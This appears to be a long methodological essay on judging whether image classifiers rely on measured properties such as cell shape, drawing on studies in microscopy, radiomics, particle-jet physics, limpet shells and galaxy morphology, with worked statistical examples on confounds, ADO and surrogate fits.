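Even a concept vector that fits well can mislead about what the network relies on. For example, a layer might have two numbers, the first equal to the cell's elongation plus the image's brightness and the second equal to brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives elongation, so the concept vector points towards a higher first number and a lower second one. If the score depends only on the second number, moving along the vector changes the score, and the method reports sensitivity to elongation. But stretching a real cell would change only the first number, which doesn't affect the score.

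The auditor can avoid this error by predicting the activity from the measurement, rather than the measurement from the activity. In the example, only the first number changes with elongation, so the sensitivity is correctly zero. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the equivalent for yes-or-no properties, which is the direction from the average activity of images without the property to the average of images with it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that this kind of vector is less affected by noise. Confounds can still affect it, because if elongated cells are usually grainy, the average activity will differ for both reasons. Concept vectors have also failed in cases where researchers already knew what the network relied on.

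### What the cut-off leaves out

Vecchi and colleagues excluded from interpretation any measurement whose correlation with the score was between −0.2 and 0.2, which removed four of the six. They reasoned that a measurement uncorrelated with the network's prediction is unlikely to be relevant to it. The rule has some merit, because regression will produce a vector for any list of numbers, and the filter removes some of the meaningless ones.

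A network can rely on a property that doesn't correlate with its score. For example, a network might give a high score to cells that are either elongated or grainy, but not both. In a collection with equal numbers of all four combinations, neither property correlates with the score, yet changing either one reverses the decision. *cc-Shapley* (2026) works through a formula of this kind, in which each of two features has zero importance alone and non-zero importance once the other is known. A score that is highest for moderately elongated cells and low at both extremes can also have zero correlation with elongation.

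A network may also use one property to correct for another. Suppose a camera adds speckle everywhere, and the network estimates a cell's graininess by subtracting the speckle in the background from the variation inside the cell. If the correction is perfect, the score does not correlate with background speckle, but software that smoothed only the backgrounds would raise every score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses properties like this speckle, which have no association with the correct answer but help a model remove a disturbance from something that does. The paper tentatively treats a feature as important only if it is associated with the answer, which would exclude the speckle. Leaving it out of an audit of reliance would be a mistake, because a laboratory whose software smoothed the backgrounds would get different scores.

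The cut-off is also sharper than the data justify. With 240 cells, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the two branch measurements might belong on the other side of the cut-off. Tracing errors would weaken their correlations further, as mask errors do.

The exclusion did little harm in this study because Vecchi and colleagues still published the Br scores and marked them as excluded, so readers can see that the scores' direction was inconsistent. Other auditors should do the same. If they reported only the results that passed the cut-off, they could never use a concept vector to find anything that the correlations had missed.

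### Naming the parts of a network

Researchers have also used measurements to label individual parts of a network. Foroughi pour, White and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning features encode interpretable morphologies within histological images*, took a network trained on everyday photographs, fed it slides of tumours and examined the 2,048 numbers in its final pooling layer. One of them, number 983, had a correlation of 0.69 with the density of cells in frozen slides of breast tumours, but only 0.24 in breast tissue preserved in paraffin. For one type of lung cancer, the correlation was higher in paraffin (0.61) than in frozen slides (0.28). How well the label "cell density" fits number 983 therefore depends on how the laboratory prepared the tissue.

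This study counted cells but did not measure their outlines. It also needed no trained classifier. Foroughi pour and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it means the correlations describe what the network's features contain, not how a diagnosis uses them. They also found 105 other features that correlated strongly with feature 983 in breast cancer, so its label is not exclusive. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Activation Maps with Hand-crafted Radiomics Features* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues compared a network's activity with measurements of childhood brain tumours and found correlations with shape, brightness and texture.

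The most systematic attempt at labelling is *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026). Earlier work from the same line of research had shown that networks trained on photographs of crops and weeds could often classify a 20 × 20 pixel patch containing little or none of the plant. On one two-class collection, they classified 91% of such patches correctly on average. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of the patches the networks' hidden neurons respond to. Here, a hidden neuron is one feature map, averaged over its positions to give a single number.

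The researchers studied four network designs on five image collections, at three depths in each network. In each layer, they chose 50 neurons whose activity varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence. A program called UDAT then computed 338 descriptors of each image patch, in 13 families including texture, edges, brightness and shape, and the researchers divided each descriptor's range into intervals.

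To name a neuron, Dalal and colleagues took the patches that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to no more than 20%. A second program used 70% of these patches to search for a logical statement that was true of the strong patches and false of the weak ones, such as "one measure of striped texture lies between 0.105 and 0.150". On the remaining 30%, they checked whether patches that fitted the statement activated the neuron more than the rest, requiring a statistically significant difference and at least a medium effect. A medium effect means that a patch fitting the statement activates the neuron more than one that doesn't in about two out of three comparisons.

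Out of 105,000 combinations of neuron and descriptor family, 48,013 reached the final test and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested. The success rate fell with depth, from an average of 40% in the middle layers to 27% further on and 12% in the deepest. It also differed greatly between descriptor families:

| Descriptor family | Pairs that passed | Depths tested |
|---|---|---|
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | Middle only |
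| Gabor filters (striped texture) | 60.9% | Middle only |
| Tamura texture | 48.5% | All three |
| Object statistics (count, area, holes) | 8.5% | Deepest only |
| Zernike moments (shape) | None testable | Two deeper levels |

The study's design does not support the conclusion that the networks represent texture and edges but not shape. Dalal and colleagues chose which families to test at which layers on the advice of a language model, Claude Sonnet, so they tried edge statistics only where every family does best and object statistics only where every family does worst. Tamura texture, the one strong family tested at all depths, fell from 55% in the middle layers to 34% in the deepest. For the Zernike moments, all 7,759 search runs that produced an answer returned only a statement true of every patch. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels is also mostly background and seldom contains an outline for a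 shape descriptor to measure.

The success rate did not follow the networks' dependence on background either. It was highest, at 40.5%, for a collection of sugarcane images where dependence was moderate, and lowest, at 19.2%, for a cassava collection where dependence was high. Dalal and colleagues say that their associations do not show which properties influence the classification, and they propose removing or altering the properties as the next step.

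Labels for single neurons are also limited because a network may spread a property over many neurons. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tested this on a model of signals from a neutrino detector, after converting one layer's activity into a larger set of units intended to be easier to interpret. One target was linearity, a measure of how much an event resembles a straight track. The best single unit explained 12% of the variation in linearity, compared with 53% for all the units together. A concept vector has an advantage for properties spread out like this because it uses the whole layer.

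The agricultural study did not remove a named feature and check how the decision changed. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) does this for a network that grades prostate cancer. Its names come from pathologists' annotations rather than shape descriptors, but the test would work for either. Deleting the features named for grade pattern 3 or pattern 5 removed most of the network's decisions for that pattern. Deleting any of 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched in number and activity, had a much smaller effect. This is evidence that the network relies on the named features, but it doesn't show that each name describes its feature correctly.

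### Networks that receive the measurement directly

In some systems, circularity is one of the inputs. *MesoGraph* (Eastwood, Sailem and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that distinguishes subtypes of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The cells are round in one subtype and spindle-shaped in another. A separate program finds and measures each cell. The network receives 157 measurements per cell, including circularity, and 512 numbers that an image network extracts from a small picture of the cell. Circularity ranked first when Eastwood and colleagues used a tool to estimate the importance of each input.

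Testing whether MesoGraph relies on circularity is much easier than auditing NeuriteNet, because MesoGraph receives circularity as a number and doesn't have to work it out from pixels. A researcher can test reliance on that input directly, without a concept vector, by changing its value, holding the other 668 inputs fixed and reading off the new score. However, the altered cell may be impossible, since its length, diameters and picture would still describe the old shape. An importance ranking may also split the credit between circularity and these overlapping inputs.

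The MesoGraph result does not carry over to networks that see only images. It shows that circularity is useful for this diagnosis when supplied as an input, but a convolutional network trained on the same tissue might use the staining or the arrangement of the cells. The circularity measurement is also not independent of MesoGraph. If the cell-finding program draws the outlines badly, MesoGraph bases its scores on the wrong circularities, and an auditor who used the same outlines would still find good agreement between the circularities and the scores.

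## What should be made of the part they do not account for?

The surrogate fitted to NeuriteNet left about 60% of the variation in its scores unexplained. It would be easy to conclude that 60% of the network's decision comes from something other than the traced neurites. But an unexplained remainder can have at least four causes:

- The measurements contain errors.
- The surrogate cannot form the combination of descriptors that the network uses.
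- The list lacks a descriptor, so the network relies on an aspect of shape that nobody measured.
- The network relies on something other than shape, such as texture or the background.

Explained variance cannot distinguish these causes, because each can produce the same value. The table shows four imaginary networks that score blood cells. Elongation, solidity and graininess vary independently, and each is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The surrogate is a weighted sum.

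| Network's score | What the auditor measures | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Elongation | Elongation, with errors as large as its natural variation | 50% |
| Elongation + (elongation × solidity) | Elongation and solidity, exactly | 50% |
| Elongation + solidity | Elongation only, exactly | 50% |
| Elongation + graininess | Elongation and solidity, exactly | 50% |

The remedy differs for each network. Better masks would raise the share the descriptors account for only in the network that scores elongation alone, and a more flexible surrogate would do so only in the one that multiplies two descriptors. Measuring solidity would help with the third network, and measuring graininess with the fourth. An auditor who reports 50% without trying these remedies has not shown how much of the decision depends on shape.

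### Comparing orders instead of scores

Explained variance also depends on how a network spaces its scores. Squaring scores that run from 0 to 1 changes the spacing but not the order, so every threshold on the old scores has an equivalent on the new ones. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) argue that a measure of whether two classifiers make the same decisions should ignore such changes, which rules out ordinary correlation. They introduce average decision ordering (ADO), which uses only the order of the scores.

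Let *f* be the network's score and *g* the surrogate's. For two images *x* and *x′*:

agreement = 1 if [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)] × [*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)] is zero or more, and 0 otherwise

The product is positive when both scores rank the same image higher. ADO is the average agreement over all pairs that contain one image from each class. It is 1 if the two scores order every pair the same way and ½ if their orders are unrelated. Reversing a score reverses how it orders every pair, so Faucett and colleagues replace any ADO below ½ with 1 minus its value.

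Here are three pairs, each with an elongated cell and a round one. A higher score means "more likely elongated", and the threshold is 0.5.

| Pair | Network: elongated, round | Surrogate: elongated, round | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3 | Yes, both correct |
| B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | Yes, both wrong |
| C | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.9 | No, only the network is correct |

The network and the surrogate make the same decision on all six cells and are right on three, so their accuracy is the same. AUC (AUROC) is the share of pairs ordered correctly. Over these three pairs, rather than all nine possible ones, it is 2/3 for the network and 1/3 for the surrogate. ADO over the same three pairs is 2/3, because the network and the surrogate order two of them the same way, including pair B, which both get wrong. Accuracy and AUC compare a score with the correct labels, whereas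 ADO compares two scores with each other and uses the labels only to form the pairs.

An ADO well above ½ is not necessarily impressive, because two accurate scores will usually both be right. If each orders 95% of pairs correctly, they would agree on about 90.5% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Searching where the orders differ

Faucett and colleagues use ADO to look for missing measurements, starting from a large list of candidates:

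1. Train a small network on the current measurements.
2. Collect the pairs that this small network and the original network order differently.
3. Calculate each candidate's ADO with the original network on those pairs only.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ADO to the measurements and start again.

Restricting the search to these pairs matters because most reasonable candidates agree with the original network on easy pairs. The search is also fast because it trains one small network per round instead of one per candidate.

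The original network can be a better guide for the search than the correct labels. Some pairs cannot be ordered correctly from the available information, and a search guided by labels keeps returning to them. When Faucett and colleagues used labels to guide the search, the AUC never rose above 0.951, while the search guided by the network reached 0.9528 from the same starting point.

### The test on particle jets

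A jet is a narrow spray of particles produced in a collision. Some jets come from a W boson, a heavy particle that decays into two quarks, and many more come from a single quark or gluon. Faucett and colleagues turned 5 million simulated jets into 32 × 32 images, with each pixel's brightness representing the momentum deposited there. A convolutional network separated the two types with an AUC of 0.9531. A small network given six standard measurements, including the jet's mass, reached 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is small, but it is nine times its uncertainty of 0.0003.

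The 7,545 candidates were mostly energy flow polynomials. Each one multiplies the energy shares of a group of pixels by the distances between them, with various powers, and sums the results over all such groups. The winning candidate uses groups of four pixels and gives extra weight to the energetic ones. Adding it to the six standard measurements raised the AUC to 0.9528, which closed the gap to within the uncertainty.

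The decisions did not become more alike, though. ADO with the convolutional network was 0.971 both before and after the addition, so the seven measurements and the network still ordered about 3% of pairs differently. Each misorders about 4.7% of pairs, and together these figures imply that both are wrong on about 3.3% and each alone on about 1.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, ADO would be about 0.91, so the two decide in similar ways. The seven measurements match the network's accuracy without fully reproducing how it orders pairs.

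Some of the 3% may be due to chance. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, would also disagree on some pairs, and an auditor should measure that disagreement before treating the 3% as evidence of a different strategy. A network given the jet's mass, its momentum and 486 candidate descriptors had a slightly higher AUC (0.9535) than the convolutional network, and still ordered 2.2% of pairs differently.

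The search also did not single out one property. The third-ranked candidate, a count of the jet's constituents, had an ADO of 0.6205 on the disputed pairs, against 0.6207 for the top-ranked candidate, and raised the AUC almost as far, to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked candidate describes W jets more sharply, while the count describes the other jets more sharply. Either would improve the classification, so the improvement does not show which one the convolutional network relies on.

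Agreement can be much lower than in the jet study even when performance is equal. Collado, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Isolate Muons*, sorted muons, heavier relatives of the electron, by the energy deposited around them. Sixteen measurements matched the best network's AUC of 0.857, but their ADO with it was 0.900. A convolutional network with a lower AUC, 0.841, agreed more closely with the best network, with an ADO of 0.950, even though the two networks received the energy deposits in different forms.

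### Tracing a gap to its cause

Physicists compute their measurements from the same pixels or particles that the network receives. Unlike someone auditing a network that analyzes cell images, they do not draw a mask, so errors in an outline cannot cause the part their measurements leave unexplained. Faucett and colleagues give two possible explanations when a search through candidate measurements fails to match a network. The network may use information that the candidates do not contain, or it may combine the candidates in a complicated way.

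Four of the six standard jet measurements illustrate the second explanation. They are ratios of candidate measurements, and the search might not find them unless someone had put the ratios on the list. The search adds one measurement at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together. The same could happen with circularity if a list contained area and perimeter but not circularity itself. If both classes included large and small cells, neither area nor perimeter alone might order the cells usefully.

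Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (*Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, 2022) went further in looking for the cause of a gap. They simulated jets in which hypothetical dark-matter particles carry away some of the energy undetected, and compared a network with a model given 15 standard measurements. In one of six scenarios the AUCs were practically equal, at 0.754 and 0.755, yet the ADO was only 0.805. In four others the network was ahead by between 0.005 and 0.040. They searched for a new measurement to add to the model and found one for each of these four, but the additions closed only the smallest gap.

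To check whether the search was at fault, the researchers trained a separate model for every candidate, which takes far more computing. The results were no better, so the fast search had not overlooked a useful candidate. They then removed the parts of each jet that carried less than a set share of its momentum and retrained both the network and the measurement model on what remained. The table gives the network's lead in AUC for two of the scenarios, which differ in how much of the jet is invisible.

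| Parts removed | 30% invisible | 60% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Below 5% | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Below 10% | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Below 15% | −0.001 | 0.021 |

In the 30% scenario, the network's advantage disappeared when the faint particles were removed, so it came from those particles. The researchers warn that the advantage might not carry over to real collisions, because these faint particles depend heavily on how the simulation models them. In the 60% scenario, a gap of 0.021 remained after the strictest removal. Adding 200 more measurements reduced it only to 0.010, and a list that long is not a useful explanation because it is longer than the raw data, which averaged 60 particles per jet. The researchers concluded that their candidates could not describe the remaining information compactly.

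*Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure* (2022) reports a similar result. It compares 299 measurements with a transformer on jets that contain up to eight clusters of energy, and the transformer kept a small but significant lead.

Adding descriptors can also make a surrogate worse. Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, studied jets from top quarks and replaced ADO with distance correlation, a measure that is zero only if two sets of numbers are statistically independent. They scored each candidate together with the measurements already chosen, using the jets that were hardest for the current model to classify. With the threshold set to keep 30% of top-quark jets, a model using nine selected candidates and three basic measurements wrongly accepted about one in 1,250 other jets. A model using all of the candidates, more than 7,000, wrongly accepted one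 in 844. The longer list included the nine, so missing information cannot explain the poorer result. If an auditor fits one surrogate to hundreds of descriptors and gets a poor match, the problem may therefore be the fitting.

Das and colleagues' results also show that AUC can hide a gap. The reference network, LorentzNet, had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.982 for the selected measurements, but at the same threshold setting LorentzNet let through only one other jet in about 2,200. Their method worked equally well whether LorentzNet or the correct labels guided the selection. The chosen measurements' good performance is therefore evidence that they are useful for the task, but showing that they match LorentzNet's strategy would require comparing them with its decisions.

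### From energy patterns to outlines

The jet measurements describe how energy is spread across an image, without using a mask or outline. The jet studies therefore test a way of comparing measurements with networks, not the value of circularity or elongation. Das and colleagues list uses of the ADO search on W jets, muons, electrons and semi-visible jets, all in particle physics. There appears to be no published use of it on photographs or microscope images.

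ADO would transfer easily because it needs only the network's scores, the surrogate's scores and the class of each object, which any audit with a surrogate already has. The search is harder to transfer because it needs a broad list of candidate descriptors. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate the choice of that list, and add that automation might not be desirable, because the list determines what kind of explanation the search can produce. For cells, a program such as UDAT could supply several hundred descriptors of shape and texture.

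The small number of objects is a bigger obstacle. An audit of 240 cells, half from each class, has 14,400 pairs with one cell from each class. If the network and the surrogate disagree on 3% of them, the search can use only 432 pairs, and many of those share the same few cells. With so few cells, the best of several thousand candidate measurements could easily have come out on top by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the measurement on some of the cells and check on the others that it raises the ADO.

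### Adding the descriptors to the network

In a related test, researchers give the network the descriptors as extra inputs, or combine them with activations from its internal layers, and retrain the final classifier. If performance improves, the network was not making full use of the information in the descriptors. If it doesn't, the network may already have that information, or the information may be useless for the task.

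In *Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020), seven standard measurements separated simulated electrons from jets with an AUC of 0.945. A convolutional network working from images reached 0.972, and adding the seven measurements raised this only to 0.973. The paper concludes that the network had captured the information in those measurements. The ADO search found a single measurement that, when added to the seven, raised their AUC from 0.945 to 0.970, closing most of the gap with the network.

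If giving a network shape measurements doesn't improve its predictions, the measurements add nothing useful to what it already uses, but the network may still ignore shape. For example, if elongation and graininess always occurred together, a network that relied only on grain would gain nothing from being given elongation.

The test is common in medical imaging, where radiomics is the practice of computing fixed descriptors of shape, brightness and texture from an outlined tumour and giving them to a simple classifier. Demircioğlu (2023), in *Deep Features from Pretrained Networks Do Not Outperform Hand-Crafted Features in Radiomics*, compared such descriptors with the internal numbers of 20 networks on ten collections of CT and MRI scans, each from between 53 and 244 patients. The networks had learned from other images and received no further training. The comparison used a new classifier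 for each set of inputs:

| Inputs | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Shape descriptors only | 0.723 |
| All hand-crafted descriptors | 0.789 |
| All hand-crafted descriptors except shape | 0.791 |
| Best network (ConvNeXt V2) | 0.775 |
| Best network + shape descriptors | 0.778 |

Adding shape descriptors improved the AUC by 0.02 on average across all the networks. The gain for the best network was 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demircioğlu suggests that the network may already extract some shape information, such as the size of the tumour in each slice, or that shape may not be critical for these diagnoses.

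The first explanation is plausible because each image included the tumour's mask as one of its three colour channels, so the network received the outline directly. The table gives some support to the second. Shape descriptors alone predict better than chance, but removing them from the full set did not make predictions worse, so the brightness and texture descriptors probably carry much of the same information. The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and it examined what general-purpose networks contain, not what a network trained for one diagnosis relies on.

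Results from a single collection are particularly unreliable. On one set of breast scans, Demircioğlu found an AUC of 0.671 for the hand-crafted descriptors and 0.788 for one network combined with all of them, but the best network overall got 0.661 on the same scans. *Fusion model combining ultrasound-based radiomics and deep transfer learning with clinical parameters* reports that combining descriptors with a network's internal numbers raised the AUC for predicting the spread of cervical cancer from 0.702 to 0.753. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure, 0.649 to 0.856, includes the lower one, and the higher figure came from the best of eight classifiers.

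Newer comparisons use foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026) compares a foundation model with radiomics for predicting whether head and neck cancer will spread to distant organs. With clinical information about the patients included, the AUC was 0.791 using the foundation model's numbers and 0.772 using radiomics. Without it, radiomics scored higher, at 0.718 against 0.707. Two models could score this closely whether they use the same information or quite different information, and calculating the ADO between them would help to show which.

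*Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for using only one way of outlining the tumour and one classifier. It tests five ways of extracting features, seven classifiers and three choices of outline on five clinical tasks. Varying the outline matters especially for an audit, because a gain from adding shape descriptors could depend on how the tumour was outlined.

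A comparison also needs a task that can separate good inputs from poor ones. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested CellProfiler's hand-crafted measurements of cells on RxRx3-core, a benchmark built from microscope images. The measurements scored 0.17, and an untrained network with random weights scored 0.19. The paper suggests that both may benefit from similar shortcuts and notes that the benchmark cannot clearly distinguish them. An auditor who runs the added-descriptor test should include an untrained network, because a gain over a trained network means little if random weights do as well.

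## If the measurements and the network agree, what else could explain it?

Suppose a network's score for a cell is a measure of how grainy its texture is. In the collection, grainier cells tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.8 between texture and elongation. An auditor who measures only elongation will find that it explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the scores. That is well above the 39.6% that six measurements explained for NeuriteNet, but lengthening a cell without changing its texture would not change its score.

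### Adjusting for a confound

The usual remedy is to measure the confound, here texture, and regress the scores on texture and elongation together. This works if the auditor measures texture exactly, because the regression then gives texture a coefficient of 1 and elongation a coefficient of 0.

It fails if the texture measurement contains errors. If they are random and have a variance of 0.25, the two coefficients satisfy these equations:

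*b*(elongation) + 0.8 × *b*(texture) = 0.8

0.8 × *b*(elongation) + 1.25 × *b*(texture) = 1

The 0.8 on the left is the correlation between the two properties, and 1.25 is the variance of the texture measurement, including measurement error. The right-hand sides are the covariances of the two measurements with the score. The solution is 0.2 ÷ 0.61 = 0.33 for elongation and 0.36 ÷ 0.61 = 0.59 for texture.

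Elongation gets credit because it carries information about the texture that the measurement missed. Among cells with the same measured texture, the longer ones tend to be grainier in reality, so their scores are higher. The worse the texture measurement, the more credit elongation gets:

| Error variance of the texture measurement | Explained by texture alone | Explained by texture and elongation | Coefficient of elongation |
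|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 96% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 85% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 74% | 0.59 |
| Texture not measured | – | 64% | 0.80 |

With an error variance of 0.25 and 240 cells, elongation would pass any usual test of statistical significance. But a network that did use elongation could produce the same regression. Its score would be 0.33 times the elongation plus 0.59 times the texture as the auditor measured it, plus a contribution from something unmeasured. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the coefficients whether the network uses elongation.

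*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem using ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together because both rise with the temperature. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation was real. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to have a connection with drowning independent of temperature in 92% of runs.

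A larger sample makes this error more likely, because the regression can then detect a smaller leftover association. Better measurements help, but a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, is not enough. The texture measurement with an error variance of 0.25 has this reliability (1 ÷ 1.25).

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the assumption that both measurements are equally unreliable. When only the confound's measurement has errors, the false association grows steadily as that measurement gets worse, as in the table above, so a very poor measurement is less safe than a mediocre one. Shape audits are often close to this case, because elongation can be measured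 well from a good mask, while there are hundreds of texture descriptors and no agreement on which one a network would use.

An auditor who knows the size of the errors can correct for them. In the example, replacing 1.25 with 1 in the second equation brings the coefficient of elongation back to 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the reliability of each measurement into the calculation. To estimate the reliability, the auditor could photograph the same cells twice and compare the texture values, but this reveals only random errors. If the network responds to fine speckle and the descriptor measures coarse stripes, the texture values will agree, and the regression will still attribute the speckle's effect to elongation.

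Adding more texture descriptors helps if their errors are independent. Averaging five measurements, each with an error variance of 0.25, reduces the error variance to 0.05 and the coefficient of elongation to 0.10. But descriptors computed from one photograph share its blur and lighting, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, gives an extreme example from survey research. Press used data from a large survey to "prove" a deliberately implausible hypothesis about drug use, even after regressing out more than 20 confounding variables. In a simulation where one unmeasurable variable influenced many correlated confounders, part of the false association persisted as Press adjusted for more of them.

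The NeuriteNet surrogate contained no texture measurement at all, so any texture that varies with neurite alignment could have contributed to the 39.6%.

### Limpet shells from two populations

The limpet study by Hollister and colleagues combines a trained network with saliency maps, shape descriptors and control networks. It covers four species from the coasts of California and Baja California. Genetic studies had divided each species into a northern and a southern population, but nobody had noted a visible difference between the two. The researchers photographed the shells on a black background with the same camera, distance and lighting, then trained networks to identify each shell's population. They repeated each experiment 100 times, each time with a new random set of 120 training images per population.

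They report the F1 score, which combines the share of shells assigned to a population that actually belong to it with the share of that population's shells that the network identifies. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing between two equally common classes scores about 0.5. The table gives one median F1 for each species, from photographs of either the upper (dorsal) or the lower (ventral) side.

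| Species | Median F1 | Where the saliency maps pointed | Descriptors that differed between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fissurella volcano* | 0.925 (ventral) | The keyhole, an opening at the top of the shell | All five, measured on the keyhole |
| *Lottia conus* | 0.904 (ventral) | Tips of the ridges | Circularity, solidity, extent |
| *Lottia gigantea* | 0.575 (dorsal) | Spread out | Eccentricity, width |
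| *Lottia strigatella* | 0.963 (dorsal) | Spread out | Circularity, extent, width |

For *F. volcano*, the evidence seems to fit together well. The network sorts the shells accurately, and the saliency maps highlight the keyhole. Northern keyholes are narrower, less circular and more indented, and all five descriptors differ between the populations at P < 0.001.

Hollister and colleagues checked the descriptors against the populations, not against the network's scores, so the differences they found describe the shells and do not show which clue the network uses.

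The five descriptors also provide fewer than five separate pieces of evidence. The researchers rescaled every mask to a long axis of 1, so the width is 1 ÷ elongation and the eccentricity is √(1 − width²). A rank-based test like theirs should give the same result for width and eccentricity.

P < 0.001 also doesn't mean that a descriptor separates the populations well. If the researchers measured the keyholes of all 181 northern and 371 southern shells, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations would be enough to reach it. Such a descriptor would sort only about 56% of shells correctly. Hollister and colleagues give the size of the difference for one descriptor, width, with the average northern keyhole 12% narrower than the average southern one. To know how well width could sort the shells, one would also need to know how much individual shells vary around these averages.

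The other species show why such differences are weak evidence that a network relies on shape. Descriptors differed between populations in all four species, but the networks' F1 scores ranged from 0.575 to 0.963. The network for *L. gigantea* did little better than guessing. The network for *L. strigatella* was the most accurate, but Hollister and colleagues suspect that cues other than outline, such as colour bands or surface patterns, explain its high score. An auditor who looked only at the descriptors would have found much the same evidence of reliance on shape in *L. strigatella* as in *L. conus*.

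#### What the mixed labels rule out

Hollister and colleagues also trained control networks, replacing each species' two populations with two artificial classes that each contained equal numbers of northern and southern shells. These networks had a median F1 of about 0.5. In the abstract, Hollister and colleagues take the gap between this score and the score for the real populations as confirmation that the shells have features specific to each population.

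The control shows that the networks cannot sort arbitrary groups of shells, so the high scores are not a product of the testing procedure. But mixing the labels removes every cue linked to population at once, including keyhole shape, colour, wear and anything about how or where the researchers obtained the shells. A network that recognised northern shells by a stain from the local rock would score highly on the real labels and about 0.5 on the mixed ones, just as a network that used keyhole shape would.

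Location is the hardest of these cues to exclude. Every collecting site lies on one side of the genetic boundary, so a network that had learned what shells from each site look like would also assign them to the right population. Hollister and colleagues limited each site to 100 shells in the training pool, which stops one large site from dominating. But they drew the test shells from the same sites, so recognizing a site's peculiarities would also help in the test. Training on some sites and testing on others would be more informative.

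The keyhole difference reportedly appears at every site, so one unusual beach is unlikely to have produced it. This doesn't show that the network uses the difference.

Some other cues are less of a concern. The photography was uniform, so the images should differ little in camera or background, and Hollister and colleagues found no significant difference in shell size between the populations. The shells came from both fieldwork and a museum, and they acknowledge that shell surfaces may differ slightly between the two sources. That cannot explain the result for *L. strigatella*, because all of its shells came from fieldwork.

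#### What the cropped images show

To test the keyhole more directly, Hollister and colleagues cropped the photographs of *F. volcano* to the keyhole and a small margin and ran the classifier on the crops. The median F1 was about 0.70. They conclude that the keyhole is the main feature the network uses, but not the only one.

The crop shows that the keyhole region contains enough information to do clearly better than guessing, but that region includes the colour, grain and wear of the rim as well as its outline, so the result does not show that shape is responsible. On the cropped images, the saliency maps highlighted the edge of the keyhole, especially where the average outlines of the two populations differ. This fits the shape explanation, but any difference in the rim's colour or wear would also appear at the edge.

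To support calling the keyhole the "principal" feature, the researchers would also need to run the opposite experiment, covering the keyhole and leaving the rest of the shell visible. If F1 stayed near 0.9, the rest of the shell would be a better source of information than the keyhole. The evidence that the keyhole is not the only feature also has another possible explanation. Hollister and colleagues write that they re-submitted the crops to the classifier, which leaves open whether they retrained it. A network trained on whole shells might do worse on crops because it has not seen a keyhole fill the frame.

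Hollister and colleagues note that the regions highlighted in the saliency maps may not be biologically meaningful, and that reflections or small differences in lighting can also produce a highlight. They also don't know whether the populations' shells differ because of their genes or their surroundings. In a related species, the keyhole narrows towards the cooler part of the species' range. If water temperature affects the keyhole, a network that relied on the keyhole could misclassify a northern shell that grew in unusually warm water.

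Their suggestions for further work include photographing shells from other angles and under other lighting, and measuring colour and surface pattern as well as outline. Adding those measurements would make the descriptor comparison fairer, though errors in measuring texture would limit the improvement.

### A consistency check on galaxies

Astronomers have used a similar comparison to check a network's output. In *Deep Learning Assessment of galaxy morphology in S-PLUS Data Release 1*, Bom, Cortesi and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate spiral galaxies from early-type galaxies, which are smooth and have no spiral arms. Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project had labeled the 4,232 training galaxies by eye. The network was about 98% accurate on galaxies held out of training.

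Bom and colleagues then measured two properties with a separate program. Concentration compares the radius that contains 90% of a galaxy's light with the radius that contains 50%, and it tends to be higher in early-type galaxies. Entropy is higher when a galaxy's pixels are spread more evenly over the range of brightness values, and it tends to be higher in spirals. Both describe how light is distributed inside the galaxy, so they aren't shape descriptors, but the comparison works the same way. If the network's classes are right, its spirals and early-type galaxies should differ in both measurements.

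The result depended on the group of galaxies:

| Group | Galaxies | Separation of the network's two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by volunteers, used for training | 4,232 | Clear |
| Ambiguous to the volunteers | 4,686 | Poor |
| No volunteer label | 3,274 | Better than the ambiguous group, with more scatter than the training group |

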